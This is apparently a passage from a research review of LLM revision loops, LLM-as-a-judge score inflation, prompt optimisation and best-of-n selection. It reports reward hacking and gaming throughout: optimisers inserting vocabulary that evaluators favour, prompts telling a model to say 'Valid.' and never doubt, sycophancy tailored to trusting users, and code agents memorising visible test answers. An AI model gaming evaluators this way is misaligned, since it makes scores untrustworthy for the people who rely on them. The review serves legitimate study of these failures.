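| Revision 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
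| Revision 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first revision is almost entirely a paraphrase and adds no new incidents. An aching head becomes a throbbing headache, and "raining very heavily" becomes "heavy rain". The evaluator had given the details a 5, with feedback that they were vague and lacked vivid sensory description. After the revision, it raised that mark to 8, and its feedback praised the vivid sensory descriptions.

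The second revision adds two sentences at the end about how the experience shaped the writer's understanding of leadership and fostered "an environment of motivation and collaboration". The evaluator raised the depth score from 7 to 9 for this. That looks wrong, because the rubric assigns 4 to 6 to a general restatement of the writer's belief. Here the generator and the evaluator do seem to make the same mistake of treating a statement that the writer has reflected as reflection.

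Against their instructions, the evaluator offered no suggestions on the second revision and the generator returned it word for word as the third. The evaluator then lowered its mark for depth from 9 to 8 and its mark for details from 9 to 7. Its comments on the two drafts begin with an identical paragraph, but the second set adds a request for more detail about how the writer inspired the team.

Pan and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model picks each word partly at random, so the same text can get different marks. Here, chance or the longer history changed the mark for one criterion by two points, though the essay was the same. The two added sentences had raised the depth mark by as much one round earlier. The marks also fell, which doesn't fit the idea that the evaluator simply raises them with each new version.

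The fourth revision leaves out the requested detail about the team. It adds two more sentences of general reflection and deletes the writer's joke near the end, a casual "did I mention" about finishing in the top three. The joke was probably the clearest sign of the writer's personality in the essay. The mark for details still rises, and style reaches 9, its highest mark. The fifth revision adds one more sentence about becoming an empathetic leader, and the marks return to exactly what they were for the third.

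The average of the five marks rose from 5.8 to 7.6 in the first round and to 8.6 in the second, then alternated between 8.0 and 8.6.

### Why the online judge's marks rose

Pan and colleagues suggest that a generator and an evaluator built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way, so the generator produces what the evaluator wrongly rewards. The added sentences about leadership are a good example. In the simplest version of this explanation, the misreading comes from the model's weights, so the offline judge should have scored those sentences as highly as the online judge did. But its scores stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that the dialogue history caused the inflation.

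The explanation can still hold if the misreading develops during the conversation. Once praise for the "vivid sensory descriptions" is in the history, the evaluator tends to repeat it and the generator tends to keep whatever prompted it. The GPT-3.5 transcript fits this account, because the evaluator uses the same sentence about vivid sensory descriptions in four consecutive responses, covering three different drafts. The account would also explain why the marks diverged most clearly when both roles were given the same rounds.

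A simpler explanation involves only the evaluator's history. An evaluator whose context includes its earlier criticisms, followed by a new draft meant to address them, may score the draft as if it did address them. If this were the full explanation, scores should also inflate when the evaluator's context includes three rounds and the generator's includes only one. Pan and colleagues found no significant divergence with unequal histories, but this is only weak evidence against the simpler explanation. Suppose the scores diverged by 1.0 points with equal histories and by 0.6 with unequal ones, each with a standard error of 0.4. Only the first result would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference between the two would be 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.57, which could easily be chance.

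*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the simpler account, that merely seeing a history inflates scores. Six models scored answers to open-ended questions that a model had refined, first on their own and then together with the refinement history. GPT-4-Turbo's average score rose from 8.31 to 8.45, while that of a model listed as ChatGPT, probably a version of GPT-3.5, fell from 5.23 to 4.94. Four models' averages rose and two fell, all by less than 0.3 points, and the average change across all six was almost exactly zero. The paper's discussion describes refined answers as consistently scoring higher, but these averages don't show that. Seeing a history does not seem to inflate scores by itself, at least when the history is a single refinement and not several rounds of marks and comments.

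The same experiments make simple self-preference a less likely explanation. ChatGPT gave its own answers an average score of 5.21, while other models gave those answers 5.72. If this was a version of GPT-3.5, the model family that inflated its scores most in the essay loop gave its own answers lower scores than other models did when there was no loop. The other five models, however, scored their own answers higher than others scored them, and Ye and colleagues advise against using one model to both write and judge.

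*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of earlier scores. Eight models scored the same 20 texts out of five. Some prompts added that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The average drop across the creative writing tasks was 0.28 points. In one scoring task, the researchers also tried warning the models to disregard the previous score, but this did not reduce the drop.

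An earlier mark in the context can therefore keep an evaluator from scoring independently. But the earlier marks in this study pulled scores down, and the researchers did not test high ones, so the result does not reproduce what happened to the essays. If evaluators are simply drawn towards earlier marks, this would have slowed the rise in the essay loop, where the earlier marks were lower. It could matter more in later rounds, by holding the marks near 8 or 9 while the essay got worse.

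Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to about 4.36 when the model was shown a prior score, and it made almost no difference whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, rather than to the score itself. If so, telling it that a text had done well might raise the score.

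If the history is the cause, the obvious remedy is to use a fresh session for each evaluation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 texts, which included code, documents and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6, clearly better than a second review in the session that had produced the text (21.7), but not reliably better than a single review in that session (27.1). These results are weak evidence because Song excluded one run after finding most of its supposed output inside the script that wrote the result files, and could not verify the other runs either. The study also measured error-finding, so it provides little evidence about inflated marks.

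A better test would have the evaluator mark finished essays from the loop with no history, with their real history, with that history minus the marks, and with the history of a different essay. This would need hardly any new human ratings, because the offline judge already tracks the human marks fairly well. Some loops avoid the issue by design. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), another study of self-refinement, the model sees only the previous round's draft or feedback.

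### What the four settings cannot settle

Twenty-three essays are a small sample, and with only three ratings per essay, the human ratings are quite noisy. The essays are also all from one genre, where a personal voice matters a lot and inventing things is a serious fault. A loop that revises instruction manuals might fail less often or in different ways.

A larger gap in the study is that the generator and evaluator always used the same model, although the amount of history they shared varied. If GPT-4 had scored GPT-3.5's revisions with the full history in view, inflated scores would have suggested that shared history is enough to cause inflation, while accurate scores would have suggested that the shared model also matters, or that GPT-4 is just a better judge.

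*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares self-review with review by a model from a different family, using questions with correct answers. Self-review caught more errors than any other arrangement but did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different family caught fewer errors, but this was the only arrangement that significantly improved accuracy. About 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% for self-review.

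Many revisions in that study changed nothing, like GPT-3.5's third revision of the choral speaking essay. The model returned the same answer after 41% of the rejections by self-review and 14% of those by the other family's model. This sometimes helped, because self-review rejected 18 correct answers. The model returned 15 of them unchanged, and the three it changed all became wrong.

These results favour a reviewer from another family, but the self-reviewer rejected good answers too readily, whereas GPT-3.5's online judge was too generous. The results therefore don't show that an evaluator from another family would have kept the essay marks closer to the human ones.

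The 2024 study also lacks a condition in which the generator revises without feedback. People might like a fifth rewrite less than the original simply because repeated rewriting weakens the writer's voice, whatever the feedback. The fall in human marks would then be partly an effect of rewriting itself, and only the rise in online marks would need a separate explanation.

### Experiments with newer models

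Nobody appears to have published a replication of the full design on models from 2025 or 2026. Several later experiments reproduce parts of it, with mixed results.

Some evidence from programming suggests that newer models are still vulnerable. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from faulty test cases and found considerable in-context reward hacking, meaning reward hacking that happens during a conversation without any change to the weights, even in the latest models it tried. Faulty tests are a much cruder signal than an evaluator's opinion of an essay, so this shows only that the general problem persists. Confusingly, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a separate paper by Pan, Jones and colleagues with a different first author, uses the same term for the harmful side effects of a model pursuing an objective in a feedback loop.

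In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a story-writing loop shows the same pattern of scores as the two essay transcripts. The evaluator sees the initial story, the new version and its own previous evaluation, and judges whether the new story is an improvement. Its scores rose most with the first rewrite and far more slowly after that. Some stories got very high scores, even 100%, after two or three rounds, and the researchers suspect that further rewriting may then have made them worse. The first rewrite may fix the obvious faults and leave little to improve, or the evaluator may raise its score merely because the writer took its advice. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human ratings of each version.

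Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, ran a revision loop on much more recent models and included a condition that the essay study lacks, in which the model revised without feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted patent applications, and a separate evaluator, called afresh for each draft, scored them from 1 to 10 and wrote a report for the next revision. With the model's quickest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds. Without the evaluator's report, it still rose to 6.33, which is 70% of that gain. With a slower and more thorough setting, revision without feedback achieved about half of the gain made with feedback. Much of the rise in an evaluator's score can therefore come from rewriting alone, with no attempt to follow the evaluator's comments.

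A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts, on average 1.85 points lower than the evaluator. The two sets of overall scores had a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The evaluator may have overrated early and late drafts equally, so these results alone are not evidence of reward hacking. Koike-Akino and colleagues do not report the attorney's scores by round, so it is unclear whether the gap grew. They warn that a higher score from the evaluator does not establish that a professional would consider the draft improved.

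*LLM Review* (2026) found almost no gap between evaluator and human scores after several rounds of revision. A small Llama model revised creative writing in response to blind peer review, and then humans and an evaluator scored the results on five qualities. Their average scores differed by no more than 0.018 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The default was three rounds, when most of the evaluator's scores peaked. Stopping there may have helped keep the gap small, since there is no reason to keep revising once the evaluator's scores have peaked. The result shows that revising in several rounds does not always make evaluator and human scores diverge.

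*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people see the improvement. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, wrote children's stories based on Persian proverbs, criticised and scored them, and revised them over three rounds. Readers then compared the first and last versions of 40 stories without knowing which was which. They preferred the last version of 26, or 65%. If readers had no real preference, they would favour the last version at least that often about 4% of the time, so refinement probably helped, but the sample is too small to show precisely how much. This is the opposite of the result for GPT-3.5, perhaps partly because the critic could check for something fairly definite, whether the story conveyed the proverb's meaning.

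The same experiment shows that a model can agree well with people about finished texts but poorly predict which draft of a text they prefer. Habibzadeh and colleagues reported scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used for the revisions. In an earlier test on 80 stories, half by people and half by GPT-4.1, its overall scores agreed well with the human average, at 0.72 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. But the change in its score between the first and last versions of a story hardly predicted which version readers preferred. Even for creativity, the criterion that predicted their choices best, the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. Using the change in Gemini's score to decide which revisions to keep might have worked little better than keeping them all.

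## Other feedback loops that change text or prompts but not the model

Like the essay loop, loops that revise translations, an agent's instructions, computer code and research papers use a score to guide changes while the model's weights stay fixed. In most of them, the score at least sometimes rises more than quality does. This happens even when the evaluator sees no earlier rounds and, with code, even when the score comes from a test rather than a language model. Quality improves most often when the loop adds information the generator lacked, such as a correct translation or the result of a new experiment.

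### Translations that the model thought it had fixed

*Pride and Prejudice* ran self-refinement for up to ten rounds on six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English, wrote text that had to include about 30 given words, and solved 100 mathematics problems. For translation, the model listed the errors in its own draft, scoring −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one, with a minimum total of −25. It then rewrote the draft and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score.

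The study measures self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the score that the model is expected to give its output i, and $\theta_i$ is the output's true quality. A positive value means that the model overrates itself. A second measure, distance skewness, is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and approaches 1 as the errors gather on one side. For most translations the "true" score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference, after a conversion to the human scale. A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and after ten rounds.

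GPT-4's average score for its own Yoruba translations rose from −6.92 to −0.52, so by the end it found almost no errors. The student's average score for those translations barely changed, from −15.0 to −15.1. Gemini's average score for its own translations rose from −8.92 to −0.72, while the student's fell from −17.3 to −18.3. GPT-3.5's bias grew less, but only because it had little room to grow, since it initially gave −2.61 to translations that the student scored at −22.2.

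One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation reversed the meaning, describing four rats that had developed the disease, and both GPT-4's score and the human score were −11. Two rounds later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "said" to "elaborated", but the rats were still developing diabetes. GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11. Fluency and understandability improved over the rounds on an automatic measure, which fits this example.

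Results were better on the word-inclusion task, where a program could check exactly whether a text contained every required word. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. By then, the model's estimate of its progress had risen much faster than its actual progress. Self-bias also grew over the rounds in mathematics.

The dialogue history seemed to best explain the inflated scores in the essay experiment, but these results complicate that explanation. Here the model saw only the latest draft or feedback, more like the offline judge in the essay experiment, and its scores still rose further above the human ones. The task may explain the difference. A model that mistranslates a Yoruba sentence because it knows little Yoruba can't find the mistake by rereading its own English. Once it has removed the errors it listed, it finds no more, even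 though the mistranslation remains.

The rule for accepting revisions probably added to the inflation. Suppose a translation never improves, but the model's score for each version varies at random with a standard deviation of three points. If the loop keeps the highest-scoring of eleven versions, the reported score will be almost five points too high on average. Scoring the final translations again would show how much of the rise came from selecting versions with high random error.

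The researchers also tested whether the models simply overrate everything. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini rephrase a separate system's translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After the rephrasing, all three models' bias rose, mainly because the translations had got worse but the models rated them higher, which general leniency doesn't explain.

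Larger model size and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias, and feedback helped more. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 stopped becoming more biased after the fifth round, while the two smaller versions continued. When a separate evaluator, InstructScore, marked the location, type and severity of each error, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily as measured by BLEURT. For the sentence about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two rounds. This shows that these models could correct mistakes once something identified them. However, InstructScore could see the reference translation, and an essay has no reference version on which to base that kind of feedback.

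### An optimiser that learned the evaluator's vocabulary

Prompt optimisation repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and scores how well the model does with them. A trick that enters the instructions affects every later answer, whereas a bad revision of an essay affects only that essay.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One model diagnosed the failed cases, another proposed an edit to the instructions, and the system kept the edit only if the pass rate did not fall. In one compliance task, the evaluator compared the agent's explanation of a problem in a contract with a human reviewer's explanation, and it gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser was not told about this weighting, but it rewrote the instructions so that the agent began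 every explanation with a boilerplate preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

Wahi calls the gain entirely lexical camouflage. The agent's ability clearly did not improve, but the starting figure was also suspect. The same kind of evaluator had failed an agent that correctly rejected a clause, because its explanation lacked a standard phrase, so some of the explanations that passed after the edit may have deserved to pass before it. The samples were also small, with fewer than 20 cases in each compliance suite. If the 23.1% comes from a single suite, it must be 3 out of 13. Since 80% of 13 is not a whole number, the number of explanations tested seems to have changed between the two measurements.

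Wahi also used a loop to improve an evaluator. The evaluator rated code directories from 1 to 5, and an optimiser revised its prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. With the revised prompt, the evaluator matched the human score exactly on 80% of a tuning subset of 15 directories, but on 51.9% of the full suite of 54.

Much of this is probably ordinary overfitting, but the labels also differ. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to imitate them, with an average error of 0.3 points, scored the other 39. If the 15 human-scored directories were the tuning subset, as seems likely, agreement on the rest was only about 41%. The imitating model's mistakes could explain part of that shortfall.

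Four rounds of rewording the rubric, with tighter definitions and new rules, did not raise agreement on the full suite above the original prompt's 46.3%, and it fell as low as 42.6%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when the evaluator had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi draws a strong lesson about structural constraints from this, but the improvement over the original prompt is only three directories out of 54.

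Some of the failures involved no misjudgment by a language model. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the evaluator's rubric with a placeholder. The evaluator then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program silently entered a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the evaluator's real ratings had been, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the prompt with the placeholder as the best, and only a human audit caught the problem. In another case, a data error had labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

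A common protection is to hold back some cases and check that the pass rate rises on those too. On Wahi's largest suite, one pass of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as real evidence that the improvement generalises, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and a repeat run with no changes could move a suite's result by one case. A larger held-out set scored by the same evaluator would not reveal that the evaluator favours certain vocabulary, because that vocabulary would work just as well on new contracts.

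### Prompts that state the exploit

An exploit in a prompt is written in ordinary language, so a reader may be able to find it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, using GEPA, a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, tries a batch of ten tasks with one of the prompts. A stronger model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus) reads the answers and their rewards and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt gets a higher reward on the same batch, it enters the pool.

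The researchers built three settings in which the reward, the proxy, could be raised dishonestly:

- In Hinted MMLU, the small model answered multiple-choice questions. Half of them contained a hint at a wrong answer, and on those the reward went to the wrong answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users asked about delusional ideas. The reward went to agreement if the user's history showed a trusting attitude to AI, and to a sensible answer if the user was sceptical.
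- In Word Chain, the model linked two words through common phrases and then had to criticise its own links. The evaluator read the criticism along with the answer, so an honest model talked itself out of its reward.

Word Chain is the only one of the three settings in which the optimiser exploits a weakness in an evaluator's judgment. In the other two, Biddulph and Carroll designed the reward to be wrong, so those settings test whether an optimiser will follow a bad reward. They print the highest-reward prompt for each setting, and for each of six kinds of hint in Hinted MMLU. Their "true reward" measures what a developer would want.

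| Setting | Reward in the loop | True reward | Hacking rate | All prompts that state the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% | 95.4% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% | 41.9% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% | 31.3% |

The hacking rate is the share of answers that used the exploit where it was available. These rates are for the best-scoring prompts, and averages were lower. In Word Chain, the average after optimisation was 47% in the runs Biddulph and Carroll used to test editing.

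The last column covers every prompt the searches found, including many that caused little hacking and so had no exploit to state. Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually stated the exploit, often in capital letters. The printed Word Chain prompt instructs the model to state "Valid." confidently for each link and never to express doubt about its answer.

The rates are weak evidence of how often an optimiser cheats without being asked, because all the printed prompts come from runs in which the researchers had asked it to look for exploits. They added this request because the optimisers seemed reluctant to suggest any. Without it, the optimisers still found the hints in Hinted MMLU easily, but in each of the other two settings only one of nine runs produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%.

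The one plain Word Chain run that led to hacking suggests that reading the prompts is not a reliable way to detect it. When that run's prompts caused hacking, they stated the exploit only about 32% of the time, compared with 93% in the runs that asked for exploits. An optimiser that finds a trick by trial and error may not describe it as a trick. Because this is a single run, the 32% could easily be unrepresentative.

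Editing the prompts helped more when the editing model was told specifically what to remove. In Word Chain, an editor told to remove instructions against self-criticism cut the average hacking rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. An editor given only a general instruction to remove exploits cut the rate to 43%. It did not treat instructions to omit the critique as cheating because it had not been shown that users asked for one.

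### Code agents and test scores

Programmers can replace the evaluator's opinion with a measurement, such as how fast a program runs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 study, examined agents that repeatedly edited code to raise such a score. On KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the score the agent could see without improving performance on a more realistic private test. On ALE-Bench, which has problems such as scheduling and packing, the figure was 46.8%.

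*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study in an appendix and builds on it. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and ran for 100 steps. On KernelBench, the visible score measured the speed of one piece of code in isolation, and the private test measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the private test grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

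Ornate prose and the right vocabulary can't raise a test score, so a proxy can clearly diverge from its target without a language-model evaluator. But the KernelBench figure probably includes some failures that involved no trick. If a piece of code accounts for 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that. The agent has then optimised something unimportant, which still counts as reward hacking under the broad definition.

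The team also had the agents review their own history for signs of cheating. On KernelBench, reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so it may be noise. Reviews after every improvement in the score lowered hacking to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

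*SpecBench* uses 30 larger programming tasks. The agent can see tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none closed the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several set-ups that gap grew as the search went on. One agent, asked to write a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

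A later paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reports the opposite result for a loop that rewrites the software around a model and keeps the versions with the best grades. Reward hacking declined over successive agents on KernelBench tasks, which were not used for selection. The results don't show which rewrites caused the decline. Still, selecting for grades doesn't always make an agent more likely to cheat, perhaps because some habits that earn good grades, such as careful checking, also discourage shortcuts.

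### Research papers revised for AI reviewers

Language models now both revise and review scientific papers. *APRES* (2026) does both in a loop that rewrites a paper to maximise its average score on a rubric. According to *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the APRES rubric predicts future citations, and the rewriting leaves experimental results unchanged. The score is therefore a proxy for citations, and it is debatable how well citations measure quality.

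In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewriting alone can change AI reviewers' scores. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, changing the presentation but keeping the scientific content. Each rewrite increased or decreased one feature, such as how boldly the paper claimed novelty or how much it stressed its favourable comparisons. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers.

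Emphasizing the reported evidence more raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and by up to 0.93 with the most susceptible combination of rewriter and reviewer. Claiming novelty more cautiously lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference (0.02 points). This is surprising because the models in Heilig's tests rated elaborate nonsense so highly, but a style that raises scores for fiction evidently may not raise them for a technical paper.

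Repeated rewriting did not help much. When the rewriter pushed all six features in the favourable direction, Opus 4.8 achieved substantial gains and GPT-5.5 almost none, and passes after the second added less. Giving the rewriter a reviewer's comments did not consistently make the second pass more effective. Low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high scores to fall. Noise in the reviewers' scores would produce that pattern even if rewriting had no effect, so the comparison between opposite versions of the same paper is more trustworthy.

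The experiment depends on the content staying the same. The rewriters had instructions to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code. A rewrite that slightly overstated a result could have passed.

Vats and colleagues let the loop change the research as well as the text. Their system revised 25 rejected and 5 borderline papers five times each, and it could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript. The AI reviewer saw only the current version, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence it. Scores rose over the rounds, and considerably more than when the system revised with the same fixed prompt every time. Reviewer comments are probably more useful to a system that can run a stronger baseline when asked for one than to a system that can only rephrase.

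The kinds of weakness that the loop fixed support this. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. The researchers had told the system to keep each paper's central contribution, which partly explains the second figure. That low figure also suggests that the reviewer was not simply becoming more lenient, since a reviewer that judged every revision more favorably would have dropped its objections about novelty too.

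A separate AI system, Stanford Reviewer, also gave later versions higher scores. This makes it less likely that the papers had merely adapted to one reviewer, but both systems may favor the same features. On a separate set of 650 papers, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.51 for Stanford Reviewer and 0.57 for the reviewer in the loop. These correlations are low enough that both could be wrong in the same direction.

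*LLM-REVal* (2025) includes a small human check of a similar loop, in which revision raised the AI reviewers' scores. The researchers compared 22 pairs of original and revised papers to see whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' criticisms, and their findings were consistent with the higher scores. This suggests that the revisions did address the criticisms, though a paper can address every criticism from a poor reviewer without improving.

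The same study found that revision could not correct one error by the language-model reviewers. Most of the human-written papers that they still scored low after six rounds were about the limitations or risks of a method. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them. An author seeking a higher score from the language-model reviewers would therefore do better to choose another topic than to improve the paper.

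### How the loops compare

The loops differ in length, in what the evaluator can see, and in whether anything outside the loop tested the result.

| Loop | What it revises | Length | What the evaluator sees | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | Translations, short texts, solutions | 10 rounds | The latest version | Reference answers; one human rater for some translations |
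| Wahi | An agent's instructions | About 5 rounds per run | The agent's answer and a reference | Human labels on contract problems |
| Biddulph and Carroll | A system prompt | Up to 1,000 scored attempts | The whole answer, including self-criticism in Word Chain | A separate true reward, partly scored by models |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Program code | 100 steps | The code's performance on visible tests | Private tests |
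| Li and colleagues | The wording of papers | Up to 3 passes | The latest version | Human scores for the original papers only |
| Vats and colleagues | Papers, code and experiments | 5 rounds | The latest version | Another AI reviewer |

The number of rounds is a poor guide to optimisation pressure, because one round for Vats and colleagues can include new experiments, while a round of translation may change two words. The pressure also depends on how freely the optimiser can search. Wahi's optimiser needed only a few rounds to find the favoured vocabulary, because it could read the failed cases and edit in response to them.

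Hiding the history from the evaluator is easy and probably worthwhile, but it did not prevent self-bias in translation, and it would not have stopped the boilerplate preamble. In both cases the evaluator made the same mistake about each new text that it would have made about the first. Measurements that the loop had not been optimising exposed the mistake, such as the student's scores for the translations or the agent's unchanged precision on the contracts.

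## Picking the best of many drafts with an imperfect score

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, is the simplest way to optimise for a score. The drafts are independent and the generator doesn't change, so we can calculate how quality changes as n grows. The result depends on which drafts the evaluator misjudges as well as on how large its errors are. Errors unrelated to quality can make the extra drafts useless, but they can't make the chosen draft worse, on average, than one picked at random. If a few bad drafts reliably get top scores, though, a developer who generates enough drafts will choose bad ones.

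### Errors that are normal and unrelated to quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where M is the score, G is the draft's true quality and ξ is the error. Suppose that quality and error both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and are independent, so the evaluator is as likely to overrate a bad draft as a good one. Measure quality in standard deviations from the average draft. If the error has a standard deviation of ε on the same scale, the correlation between score and quality is

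$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

An error that varies as much as quality does (ε = 1) gives a correlation of 0.71.

The expected quality of the winning draft takes two steps to work out. The scores have a standard deviation of 1/ρ, so the highest of n scores averages e(n)/ρ, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. For normal variables, a draft with score m has an expected quality of ρ²m. Multiplying these gives

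$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho^2 \cdot \frac{e(n)}{\rho} = \rho\, e(n)$$

With a correlation of 0.7, the figures are as follows.

| Drafts | e(n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.04 | 1.98 | 2.06 |

Quality keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, but more and more slowly. Going from 64 drafts to 256 requires writing and scoring 192 more, and improves quality by about a third of a standard deviation.

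The overstatement in the last column is the winner's curse, named for auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a general formula for it, which here reduces to e(n)(1 − ρ²)/ρ. The formula covers all of the evaluator's error, including its consistent biases. Averaging several scores of each draft from the same evaluator would therefore remove only the part of the error that varies by chance.

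The gap between score and quality nearly triples as the number of drafts rises from 4 to 256, but quality nearly triples too. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show reward hacking, and we also need to know whether quality has stopped rising.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in loops that rewrite a model's instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model proposed four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The questions had known answers, so an evaluator's biases didn't contribute to the gap. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new questions gave an estimate of the gain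 that was unbiased on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The guarantee that quality never falls covers choosing among new drafts from the same generator, but not replacing an existing text. Suppose that every rewrite makes a text one point worse and that the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of the rewrites will still appear to be improvements. Hu and Tang calculate that the error on those averages 1.53 points, so on average they look about half a point better when they are a point worse. If a loop keeps accepting such rewrites, with a new error in each comparison, the text will appear to improve steadily while it gets worse. Hu and Tang saw performance decline in some exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered ones.

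### Agreement among drafts for the same prompt

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and human judgments across drafts written for one prompt. It can be much lower than the correlation developers usually report, which pools answers to many prompts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5's scores correlated with a set of reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Recognising those prompts raises an evaluator's overall correlation but doesn't help it choose between four answers to one prompt.

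Picking the draft that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The normal model predicts 27%. Under this model, a perfect evaluator gains e(n) and an imperfect one gains ρe(n), so this share should equal ρ. Landesberg also tested five evaluators on 500 prompts, which allows a better check of this prediction.

| Evaluator | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
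|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
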